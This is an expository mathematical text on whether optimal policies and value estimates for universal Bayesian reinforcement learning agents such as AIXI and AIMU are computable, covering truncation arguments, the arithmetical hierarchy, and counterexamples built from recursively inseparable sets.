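# Computability of optimal policies and value estimates for universal Bayesian reinforcement learning agents

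## Agents, environments, values and degrees of computability

A universal Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings and has unlimited time to compute. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI combines reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's theory treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI is not computable, so no computer can run it, and researchers use it as an ideal of what an agent could do if computation were unlimited.

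Even when a program can simulate an environment, by computing the probability of every possible response to every action, there may be no program that acts optimally in it. The future has no last step, so a program cannot simulate every course of action to its end, and it may have to compare two values that it can compute only to within a small error. A harder case is an agent that does not know which environment it faces and has to find out by acting. How closely can a program approximate that agent's choices, and are the agent's own estimates of its future reward accurate? The answers depend on how "optimal" and "computable" are defined.

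### The interaction loop

At each discrete time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives a percept $e_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal{E}$. A percept consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor commands and network packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

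The history before step $t$ is the sequence $h = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ to each next action $a$, given any history $h$. An environment $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ to each next percept $e$, given any history $h$ and latest action $a$. The true environment, the one the agent faces, is $\mu$.

Textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past (a Markov decision process). Here the next percept may depend on the whole history, and an environment may contain traps, which are situations from which the agent cannot return. The drawback of this generality is that the agent may never see the same situation twice.

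A policy and an environment together produce a probability for every history, the history distribution:

$$\nu^\pi(h) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k),$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the part of the history before step $k$. If one leaves out the policy's factors, what remains is

$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k),$$

the probability that the environment responds with the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if someone feeds it the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs. An environment contains no opinion on how likely any action is, and later actions cannot affect earlier percepts.

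Leike calls this model dualistic because the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through actions. The model fits a program playing chess, but it is less accurate for an agent whose hardware is part of the world it predicts.

### Discounting, value and the effective horizon

An infinite sum of rewards can diverge, so each step gets a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$, and the weights have a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onward. The value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is the expected discounted reward still to come, as a fraction of the remaining weight:

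$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right].$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values between 0 and 1 at every time step $t$. If $\Gamma_t = 0$, the value is 0 by convention. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest value that any policy attains after $h$.

The action value $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. For optimal behaviour the two quantities determine each other step by step:

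$$Q^*_\nu(h,a) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)\,\bigl(\gamma_t r + \Gamma_{t+1} V^*_\nu(hae)\bigr), \qquad V^*_\nu(h) = \max_a Q^*_\nu(h,a),$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$. An agent that unrolls this recursion averages over percepts, which it does not control, and maximises over actions, which it does.

A policy is optimal in $\nu$ if its value equals $V^*_\nu(h)$ at every history. When actions tie for the highest action value, an optimal policy may take any of them or choose among them at random. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value falls short of the optimum by less than $\varepsilon$ at every history. A policy that is exactly optimal at the outset also acts optimally at every history it can reach, but Leike points out that a policy that is near-optimal at the outset need not remain near-optimal at later histories. It can choose very poor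 actions after a history of probability below $\varepsilon$ and still lose less than $\varepsilon$ in value measured from the outset.

Finite action and percept sets, bounded rewards and a finite total weight guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy. Without discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the agent's only reward is $1 - 1/t$, received at the first step $t$ at which it presses a certain button. No policy is optimal because waiting one more step before pressing always increases the reward, but never pressing yields no reward.

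Discounting also says how far ahead an agent needs to look. The $\varepsilon$-effective horizon at step $t$ is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left:

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\}.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so cutting the sum off at that point changes the value of any policy in any environment by at most $\varepsilon$. How the horizon behaves over time depends on the weights:

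| Discounting | Weight $\gamma_t$ | Effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime $m$ | $1/m$ up to step $m$, then 0 | $\lceil (m-t+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ |
| Geometric, $0<\gamma<1$ | $\gamma^t$ | $\lceil \log_\gamma \varepsilon \rceil$ |
| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ | about $2\sqrt{t}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + (\ln(1/\varepsilon))^2$ |
| Power, $\beta>1$ | $t^{-\beta}$ | about $(\varepsilon^{1/(1-\beta)}-1)\,t$ |

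The rows follow Leike, except that he omits the factor 2 that the definition requires in the subgeometric horizon. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a tolerance of 1%, the agent has to look 459 steps ahead at every time step. With power discounting at $\beta = 2$ and the same tolerance, it has to look about $99t$ steps ahead at step $t$, so it plans further ahead as it ages. A bounded horizon makes some later theorems easier because only beliefs about the next few hundred steps matter.

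### From Solomonoff's distribution to AIXI

Solomonoff's distribution concerns pure prediction, with no actions at all. Take a universal machine $U$, one that can run every program, and let it write its output symbol by symbol without ever erasing. Now choose its program by flipping a fair coin for every bit. The probability that the output begins with the string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \,:\, U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

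where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. The sum counts only minimal programs, those that print $x$ with no bits to spare. Every program that reproduces the data contributes, and each extra bit of length halves the contribution.

An example shows how this leads to learning. Suppose that a 100-bit program prints 010101… forever. It contributes $2^{-100}$ to $M(x)$ for every initial part $x$ of that sequence. If the symbols were coin flips, a particular string of $n$ symbols would have probability $2^{-n}$. The program's contribution is tiny, but after a few hundred symbols it is far larger than the coin-flip probability.

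One can write the same distribution, up to a constant factor, as a weighted average of probabilistic hypotheses:

$$M(x) \approx \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(x), \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over every distribution that a program can approximate from below (defined precisely later), and $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. Writing $M$ as an average makes it clear that, for each $\nu$, $M(x)$ is at least a fixed positive fraction of $\nu(x)$ for every string $x$. This property is called dominance, and most proofs about learning start from it.

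To turn a predictor into a basis for action, Hutter changed what the hypotheses are. Each one is now an environment, a program that reads the agent's actions from a separate input and writes percepts in response. The universal mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

with $\nu$ ranging over all lower semicomputable environments. After a history $h$ the weight of each environment becomes

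$$w(\nu \mid h) = w_\nu\, \frac{\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})},$$

so environments that predicted the percepts well gain weight at the expense of the others. The actions appear only as inputs, and that the agent took them is no evidence for or against anything.

AIXI is a policy that is optimal in $\xi$. After history $h$ it takes an action

$$a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*_\xi(h, a').$$

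The agent needs no separate rule for exploration, because $\xi$ reweights its hypotheses as the history grows, and so the recursion for $Q^*_\xi$ already accounts for what the agent would learn from each percept and how it would use that knowledge. The value of a fixed policy under $\xi$ is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by their current weights. For optimal values, this average is only an upper bound. Suppose two environments are equally likely and the first press of a button determines all rewards. The left button brings reward 1 forever in one environment and 0 forever in the other, and the right button does the reverse. The optimal value is 1 in each environment, so the average is 1, but the optimal value under $\xi$ is 1/2 because the agent does not know which environment it is in.

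"AIXI" names a family of policies more than a single one, because ties between actions can be broken in different ways and the weights depend on the choice of universal machine. The assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses is fairly weak. Leike observes that the computable environments include every partially observable decision problem with finitely many states, and that nothing in current physics suggests that the universe is incomputable.

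Another way to bring actions in is to leave Solomonoff's distribution as it was and apply it to the whole history, actions and percepts in one string. The joint universal distribution $M$ then assigns a probability $M(a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t)$ to the agent's behaviour as well as to the world's, and predicts the next percept by

$$M(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{M(h a_t e_t)}{M(h a_t)}.$$

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "universe" for a joint hypothesis about actions and percepts. Under such hypotheses, the agent's own actions can be evidence. Suppose one program prints "left, reward 1" forever and another prints "right, reward 0" forever. If the agent goes left, this rules out the second program before any percept arrives. Under $\xi$ no such inference is possible. The formulas for $\xi$ and $M$ look alike, but they can give different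 predictions of what an untried action would bring.

### Programs that stop producing output

The hypotheses in these mixtures are not all proper probability distributions. A program may print 010 and then loop forever without writing another symbol. It contributes to $M(010)$ but neither to $M(0100)$ nor to $M(0101)$, so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than $M(010)$. A function that assigns probabilities to strings and satisfies

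$$\nu(x) \ge \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

for every string $x$ is a semimeasure. If equality always holds and the empty string has probability 1, it is a measure. The same distinction applies to environments, with the sum running over the next percept. Both $M$ and $\xi$ are semimeasures and not measures.

The defective programs cannot simply be discarded, because no algorithm can identify them all. For any program $q$, one can build a second program that simulates $q$, prints a 0 after every simulated step, and stops printing if $q$ halts. The second program prints forever exactly when $q$ never halts. An algorithm that could decide which programs print forever would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

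The missing probability is traditionally interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that the interaction ends and no more reward arrives. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment that has a safe action and a perilous one. With their rewards halved to fit the range from 0 to 1, the safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the perilous action gives a reward of 1 but each time has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, always choosing the safe action has value 1/2 and always choosing the perilous one has value $\sum_t 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = 1/3$.

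Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tracks a real chance of death, and they propose reading it as ignorance instead. On this reading, some hypotheses have stopped predicting, and the lost probability could belong to any continuation. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, an agent that assumes the worst continuation gives it reward 0. They prove that this pessimistic reading then yields exactly the standard value, so it changes the interpretation of AIXI but not its values.

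### Degrees of computability

Values and probabilities are real numbers, and a program can print only finitely many digits of a real number in finite time. We number all programs $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and consider what a program can find out about three functions.

Let $f(n) = 2^{-s}$ if $p_n$ halts after exactly $s$ steps, and $f(n) = 0$ if it never halts. This function is computable: for any tolerance, a program can produce an approximation and guarantee the error. To know $f(n)$ to within $2^{-20}$, run $p_n$ for 20 steps. If it has halted, the value is known exactly, and otherwise 0 is close enough. Yet no program can decide for every $n$ whether $f(n)$ is greater than 0, since that is the halting problem again. Arbitrarily good approximation does not settle exact comparison. (Leike's thesis contains two definitions of "computable", and the stricter one, which requires a program to decide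 whether $f(n) > q$ for every rational $q$, excludes this function. The looser one, in terms of approximation, is the usual one.)

Now let $g(n) = 1$ if $p_n$ halts and 0 if it does not. A program can start with the guess 0, run $p_n$, and raise the guess to 1 if $p_n$ halts. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called lower semicomputable. As long as the guess is 0, nobody can tell whether it is final. Solomonoff's $M$ is also lower semicomputable. To approximate $M(x)$, we run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a total whenever we find another program $p$ that prints $x$. The total rises towards $M(x)$, but we never learn how much is still to come. The universal mixture $\xi$ is lower semicomputable too.

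The third function is $d(n,m) = g(n) - g(m)$. Its natural approximation starts at 0, rises if $p_n$ halts, and falls if $p_m$ halts. It changes at most twice and ends at the correct value, but it need not be monotone. Such a function is limit computable, meaning that some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the correct value, but need not indicate when a guess is correct. Conditional probabilities such as $M(xy)/M(x)$ behave the same way, because the approximations to the numerator and denominator both rise and their ratio can move in either direction.

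In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) compare a limit computable function to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any time and still give a provisional answer. They argue that an ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer could not otherwise approximate it and the ideal would be useless as a guide to practice.

Mathematicians rank these degrees in the arithmetical hierarchy. Three of its levels are enough to understand the results about AIXI. An oracle, mentioned in the last row, is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of a given kind.

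| Level | What it takes | A question at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $\Delta^0_1$ | A program answers and stops | Does $p_n$ halt within 1,000 steps? |
| $\Delta^0_2$ | A program's guesses converge to the answer | Does $p_n$ ever halt? |
| $\Delta^0_3$ | As for $\Delta^0_2$, but the program may consult an oracle for the halting problem | Does $p_n$ go on printing symbols forever? |

The oracle helps with the last question. A program can ask the oracle whether $p_n$ ever prints a first symbol, then a second, and so on, and keep guessing "yes" until some answer is "no". Without the oracle, no program's guesses converge to the right answer for every $n$.

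Each level contains the ones above it in the table, so an entry such as $\Delta^0_2$ is an upper bound on the task's difficulty. Lower bounds use the word "hard". A $\Sigma^0_1$-hard task is at least as hard as the halting problem, and a $\Pi^0_2$-hard task is at least as hard as deciding whether a program prints forever. For a policy, $\Delta^0_1$ means that a program reads the history and outputs the action. $\Delta^0_2$ means that, for each history, the program's proposed action may change many times before it settles, and an observer who stops the program early cannot tell whether the current proposal is final.

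## Optimal policies in a known computable environment

Suppose that an agent already knows its environment $\mu$, so it only needs to plan. Suppose also that $\mu$ is a computable measure, meaning that a program can return $\mu(e \mid ha)$ to any requested accuracy for any history $h$, action $a$ and percept $e$. Leike and Hutter call the optimal agent for this case AIMU. They state that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some computable policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal, and that some exactly optimal policy is limit computable. The results differ because a program can compute the optimal value even where it cannot determine which action attains it.

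Because $\mu$ is a measure, it is computable if it is lower semicomputable. Suppose an environment has two possible percepts, and a program that can only raise its lower bounds on their probabilities has reached 0.31 and 0.68. The probabilities of a measure add up to 1, so the first must lie between 0.31 and 0.32. This argument fails for AIXI's mixture $\xi$, which is not a measure.

The discount must also be computable, including the sum $\Gamma_t$ of the remaining weights. A program may be able to compute every weight $\gamma_t$ but not their sum. For example, suppose we run all programs in parallel and set $\gamma_t = 2^{-n}$ if program $p_n$ halts at step $t$ of this run, and $\gamma_t = 0$ if no program halts at that step. Anyone who knew the total weight could wait until the weights found so far differed from it by less than $2^{-1000}$, and would then know which of the first thousand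 programs never halt. The usual discounts (finite lifetime, geometric, subgeometric and power) do not have this problem.

### Cutting the tree at the effective horizon

Unrolling the recursion for the optimal value produces what computer scientists call an expectimax tree. It has no last level, so we cut it off after $k$ steps and pretend that all later rewards are 0:

$$\hat V_0(h) = 0, \qquad \hat Q_k(h,a) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\bigl(\gamma_t r + \Gamma_{t+1}\hat V_{k-1}(hae)\bigr), \qquad \hat V_k(h) = \max_a \hat Q_k(h,a).$$

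Here $t$ is the time step at which the agent acts after $h$. A program evaluates $\hat V_k(h)$ by working back from the ends of the branches to $h$.

How far can $\hat V_k(h)$ be from the true optimal value? As with the effective horizon, deleting all rewards from step $t+k$ onward lowers every policy's value by between 0 and $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$, so the highest value drops by an amount in the same range. Therefore

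$$0 \;\le\; V^*_\mu(h) - \hat V_k(h) \;\le\; \frac{\Gamma_{t+k}}{\Gamma_t},$$

and the same bound holds for the action values. The right-hand side tends to 0 as $k$ grows. To get within a tolerance $\eta$, the program tries $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ until it can confirm that the ratio is below $\eta$, and then evaluates the tree at that depth.

The probabilities and weights that enter the tree are approximations, which adds a rounding error. The tree is finite and uses only additions, multiplications, maxima and a division by $\Gamma_t > 0$, so the program can make this error arbitrarily small by carrying more digits. Taking a maximum does not increase the error bound, because if each of two numbers is off by at most $\rho$, so is their maximum. For example, if two action values are both approximated as 0.7000 with an error of at most 0.0001, their maximum is also 0.7000 to within 0.0001, even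 though the approximations do not determine which value is larger.

So the optimal value is computable in the usual sense. It need not be computable in Leike and Hutter's stricter sense, which requires exact comparison with every rational number. Their proof relies on a lemma that sums and products of computable functions are computable. The journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), proves this lemma only for levels above the lowest. At the lowest level, the lemma is false under the stricter definition. Let $x_n = \sqrt 2 + 2^{-s}$ if $p_n$ halts after $s$ steps and $\sqrt 2$ if it never halts, and let $y = 2 - \sqrt 2$. Both numbers are irrational, so a close enough approximation always shows on which side of a given rational they lie. But $x_n + y$ is greater than 2 exactly when $p_n$ halts. According to a footnote in the journal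 version, the results also hold under a slightly different definition. With the usual definition, the truncation argument works.

### How small errors add up

Once the values are computable to any tolerance, a natural policy is to estimate every action value and take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that each estimate is off by less than $\delta/2$. If $a$ is the chosen action and $a^*$ an optimal one, then

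$$Q^*_\mu(h,a) \;>\; \hat Q(h,a) - \tfrac{\delta}{2} \;\ge\; \hat Q(h,a^*) - \tfrac{\delta}{2} \;>\; Q^*_\mu(h,a^*) - \delta.$$

The agent thus loses less than $\delta$ by this choice if it acts optimally afterwards, because $Q^*_\mu(h,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ once and then acting optimally forever. But this agent will keep making slightly wrong choices at later steps.

To add up the losses, write $\Delta(h) = V^*_\mu(h) - Q^*_\mu(h,\pi(h))$ for the loss from the single choice that policy $\pi$ makes at $h$. The total shortfall is this loss plus the discounted average shortfall at the next step:

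$$V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) = \Delta(h) + \frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\Gamma_t}\sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\bigl(V^*_\mu(hae) - V^\pi_\mu(hae)\bigr), \qquad a = \pi(h).$$

Applying the same equation to the shortfall on the right, again and again, gives

$$V^*_\mu(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(h_{<k})\bigr],$$

where the expectation is over the histories that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$ from $h$ onward. With geometric discounting $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_t = \gamma^{k-t}$, so losses of at most $\delta$ per step can add up to $\delta(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \delta/(1-\gamma)$. To guarantee $\varepsilon$-optimality we therefore need $\delta = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)$.

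If $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, then $\delta = 0.01$, and the program must compute every action value to within 0.005. Cutting the tree after 50 steps leaves an error of up to $0.9^{50} \approx 0.00515$, which is too large. Cutting it after 51 steps leaves at most $0.9^{51} \approx 0.00464$, so 51 steps of lookahead suffice, with about 0.00036 left for rounding. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the tolerance per step is 0.001 and the lookahead is 757 steps. Neither search is practical, since even the 51-step tree has $4^{51} \approx 5 \times 10^{30}$ branches with two actions and two percepts.

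The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is tight. Suppose one action always gives reward 0.6 and the other 0.5, and neither affects anything later. For $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the worse action once lowers the value by $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, and taking it forever lowers the value by 0.1, which is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ times as much.

The published proofs do not account for this accumulation. In 2015, Leike and Hutter approximated each action value to within $\varepsilon/2$, chose the action with the highest approximation, and concluded that the resulting policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal. The journal version and Leike's thesis repeat the argument. All three define $\varepsilon$-optimality by the value of the policy actually followed, so their proofs would need to sum the losses.

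The policy in the proof can fall short of the optimum by more than the allowed $\varepsilon$. The proof approximates each value by the lowest admissible point on a grid of multiples of $\varepsilon/2$, which amounts to rounding down, and breaks ties between actions by a fixed order of preference. Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose action $\beta$ always brings reward 0.99, action $\alpha$ always brings 0.6, and the order favours $\alpha$. The action value of $\beta$ is 0.99. That of $\alpha$ is $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.951$, because it is calculated with the agent taking $\beta$ from the next step on. Both round down to 0.95, so the agent takes $\alpha$. The same happens at every step, so the policy's value is 0.6, which is 0.39 below the optimum instead of at most 0.1.

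The theorem is true, and a smaller tolerance easily repairs the proof. For geometric discounting, $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$ is small enough. For other discounts, there may be no fixed tolerance that works. With power discounting at $\beta = 2$, the current reward carries less than $1/k$ of the remaining weight at step $k$. From step 100 onward, an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 per step may therefore choose reward 0 over reward 1 at every step, and end up with value 0 where 1 was available. A tolerance that shrinks over time avoids this. If the loss at step $k$ is below $\varepsilon\, 2^{-k}$, the total is below $\varepsilon$ for every discount, because $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_t$ never exceeds 1. The agent then has to look further ahead over time, by about 6.6 more steps at each time step for $\gamma = 0.9$, but it remains computable.

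### Why ties block exact optimality

With zero tolerance, the program halts only if one action is strictly better than all others, since a close enough approximation then identifies it. If two actions tie for best, the program runs forever, because no approximation can rule out that one of them is ahead by less than the current error.

A program can still guess an optimal action, and its guesses converge, so an exactly optimal policy is limit computable. The program lists the actions in a fixed order. At stage $k$, it computes all action values to within $2^{-k}$ and strikes out every action whose estimate lies more than $2 \cdot 2^{-k}$ below the highest. Its current guess is the first action still on the list. An optimal action is never struck out, because no action has a higher true value. A suboptimal action is struck out once the error is small enough relative to the gap between its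 value and the optimal value. The guesses therefore converge to the first optimal action on the list after at most $|\mathcal{A}| - 1$ changes, but the program cannot in general signal that the last change has happened.

A cleverer program might still find exactly optimal actions without deciding whether there is a tie, since either action is optimal in a tie. Suppose that $\alpha$ earns a reward if and when $p_n$ halts, and $\beta$ never earns anything. No program can decide for every $n$ whether the two actions tie, but "always take $\alpha$" is a computable optimal policy. To ensure that no computable policy is optimal, we need an environment in which the agent sometimes has to choose $\alpha$ and sometimes has to choose $\beta$, and no computable rule chooses correctly in every case.

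A classical pair of sets from computability theory provides this. Let $A$ be the set of all $n$ for which program $p_n$ halts with output 0 on input $n$, and let $B$ be the set of all $n$ for which it halts with output 1. The sets are disjoint, and a program can list the members of each by running every $p_n$ on input $n$ in parallel. But no program can separate them, which would mean outputting 1 on every member of $A$, 0 on every member of $B$, and either 0 or 1 on every other input. Suppose some program $p_m$ did. If $p_m$ outputs 1 on input $m$, then $m$ is in $B$, so it should have output 0. If it outputs 0, then $m$ is in $A$, so it should have output 1. Logicians call such a pair recursively inseparable.

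At each step, the environment shows observation 1 or 0 with probability 1/2 each, until the first 0 appears. Let $n$ be the number of 1s before it. The agent then chooses action $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and its later actions have no effect. After that choice, the environment runs $p_n$ on input $n$, one instruction per time step. If the program halts with output 0, which means that $n$ is in $A$, the environment gives reward 1 at that step provided the agent chose $\alpha$. If it halts with output 1, which means that $n$ is in $B$, the environment gives reward 1 at that step provided the agent chose $\beta$. All other rewards are 0.

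This environment is a simple computable measure, since every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1 and a program can compute it exactly. Let the discount be geometric with factor $\gamma$. If $n$ enters $A$ exactly $s$ steps after the first percept following the decisive action, then $\alpha$ has value $(1-\gamma)\gamma^s$ and $\beta$ has value 0, so an optimal policy must choose $\alpha$ however large $s$ is. If $n$ is in $B$, an optimal policy must choose $\beta$. If $n$ is in neither set, both actions have value 0 and either is optimal. So the set of $n$ for which an optimal policy chooses $\alpha$ contains all of $A$ and none of $B$. If the policy were computable, it would computably separate the two sets. Hence no exactly optimal policy for this environment is computable.

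A computable stochastic policy cannot be optimal either. An optimal policy must choose $\alpha$ with probability 1 when $n$ is in $A$ and with probability 0 when $n$ is in $B$, so approximating that probability to within 1/4 would again separate the sets. The same holds if the policy need only be optimal from the outset, because every $n$ occurs with positive probability. An approximately optimal policy, however, is easy to write down. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.001, the policy can run $p_n$ for 44 instructions, choose the matching action if it halts with output 0 or 1 in that time, and otherwise choose any action. This is enough because a reward that arrives later is worth at most $0.1 \times 0.9^{44} \approx 0.00097$.

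The example does not depend on chance either. Let the environment be deterministic, and let the agent's action at step $n$ be its answer for $n$. At each later step, the environment runs one more instruction of a program the agent has already answered for, returning to each such program infinitely often. It gives reward 1 if the program halts on that instruction and the agent's answer was right. An optimal policy must therefore produce an infinite sequence of actions that is right about every $n$ in $A$ or $B$, and if the policy were computable, the sequence would be too.

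Game theorists found the same phenomenon well before the work on AIXI. If one player in a repeated game follows a fixed computable strategy, that strategy is a computable environment for the other player, whose payoffs are the rewards. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, showed that in many discounted repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response. Leike and Hutter give the upper bound for AIMU but no matching lower bound. The inseparable sets show that one cannot improve their upper bound from "limit computable" to "computable" for all computable environments.

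### When an exactly optimal policy is computable

The simplest sufficient condition is that every history has a unique best action. The striking-out procedure then ends with a single action on the list, and the program can stop and take it. The program does not need to be given the size of that action's advantage over the others. It would also be enough to give the program the number of optimal actions at each history, since it could then wait until only that many remain.

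An optimal policy is also computable if the agent has a fixed finite lifetime and all probabilities, rewards and discount weights are given as fractions. The tree is then finite and every number in it is a fraction, so the program can compare action values exactly, detect ties, and break them by any fixed rule.

The third case has an infinite future but a finite description. In a finite Markov decision process, the agent sees which of finitely many states it is in, and nothing earlier matters. With geometric discounting, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. There are only $|\mathcal{A}|^{|S|}$ such policies for a set $S$ of states. The values of each one solve a system of linear equations, and if the probabilities, rewards and discount factor are fractions, the solutions are fractions too. Suppose that a machine is either good or worn and that $\gamma = 9/10$.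 Running a good machine brings reward 1 and leaves it worn with probability 1/2. Running a worn machine brings reward 1/2 and leaves it worn, while repairing it brings 0 and makes it good. An agent that always runs the worn machine has value $1/2$ there. For an agent that repairs it, the values $G$ (good) and $W$ (worn) satisfy

$$G = \tfrac{1}{10} + \tfrac{9}{10}\bigl(\tfrac12 G + \tfrac12 W\bigr), \qquad W = \tfrac{9}{10}\,G,$$

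so $G = 20/29$ and $W = 18/29$. Since $18/29 > 1/2$, repairing is optimal, and the program has established this without looking ahead at all. Trying every policy is slow, but better methods exist. Leike and Hutter cite a result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) that planning in these processes is P-complete, for finite and infinite horizons. That places it among the hardest problems that a program can solve in a time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the description.

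### Existence and a general method

An optimal policy can be computable even if nobody knows how to find it. With a fixed finite lifetime, as Leike and Hutter note, only finitely many decisions matter, so a finite table can specify an optimal policy, and a program containing that table computes it. This holds even if the probabilities are available only as approximations, but then nobody may know what belongs in the table.

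The inseparable sets $A$ and $B$ give an example of this difference. For each $n$, consider an environment that lasts one step. Action $\alpha$ brings reward 1 with probability $1/2 + 2^{-s-2}$ if $n$ enters $A$ after $s$ steps, and with probability $1/2$ otherwise. Action $\beta$ does the same for $B$. A program can compute these probabilities to any accuracy from $n$. Each environment has a computable optimal policy, either "take $\alpha$" or "take $\beta$". But no single program can take $n$ and return an optimal action, because it would separate $A$ and $B$. The probabilities are all rational but are not given written as fractions, so the condition in the finite-lifetime case has to concern how the environment is described.

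This distinction disappears for $\varepsilon$-optimal policies. The truncation argument gives one program that takes any computable environment, any computable discount (with its remaining weights) and any $\varepsilon > 0$, and returns the actions of an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. The striking-out procedure also gives one program that works for every environment, and its guesses converge to exactly optimal actions. However, no single program can turn these guesses into a final answer in all cases.

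The same distinction can appear at lower levels of computing power. Nachbar and Zame note that against a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, some best response is always a finite automaton too. There may be no finite automaton that can find it, but a Turing machine can. They asked whether using Turing machines eliminates this gap in general, and their negative result above shows that it does not.

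### Planning with hidden states

A partially observable Markov decision process has finitely many states, but the agent sees only observations that depend on the state. If its parameters are rational, the process is a computable measure. A program can use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each hidden state from the history, and from these the probability of the next percept. The truncation argument therefore applies, and for any $\varepsilon$ one program finds $\varepsilon$-optimal actions in all discounted processes of this kind. Leike and Hutter write that planning in partially observable Markov decision processes is undecidable, which, taken at face value, would contradict their own theorem.

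The undecidability results concern a different question, whether some plan does better than a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, start from probabilistic finite automata, which are finite-state machines that read a string of symbols and move at random after each symbol. No program can decide, for every such machine and every threshold, whether some string takes the machine to an accepting state with a probability above the threshold. Planning for an agent that acts without observing anything is the same problem, with actions in place of symbols. They conclude that no program can decide in general whether some plan has more than a given probability of success over an unlimited horizon. They extend the result to partially observable processes, with both discounted and undiscounted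 total reward.

This is consistent with the truncation argument in the discounted case, where a program can approximate the optimal value $V^*$ to within any given error. If $V^*$ differs from a threshold $q$, a close enough approximation will show which is larger, so whether $V^*$ exceeds $q$ can be undecidable only when the two are equal. As with tied actions, no approximation can confirm equality. Undiscounted problems are also harder because they have no effective horizon, so truncating the tree gives a lower bound on the value but no bound on the value omitted.

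The theorem also rules out only a general method that works for all processes and thresholds. For any one process and threshold, the answer is either yes or no, so some program prints it. The theorem therefore does not imply that some particular partially observable process lacks a computable exactly optimal policy. The environment built from inseparable sets does lack one, but it is not a finite-state process, because it has to remember an arbitrarily large $n$ and simulate a program with unlimited memory.

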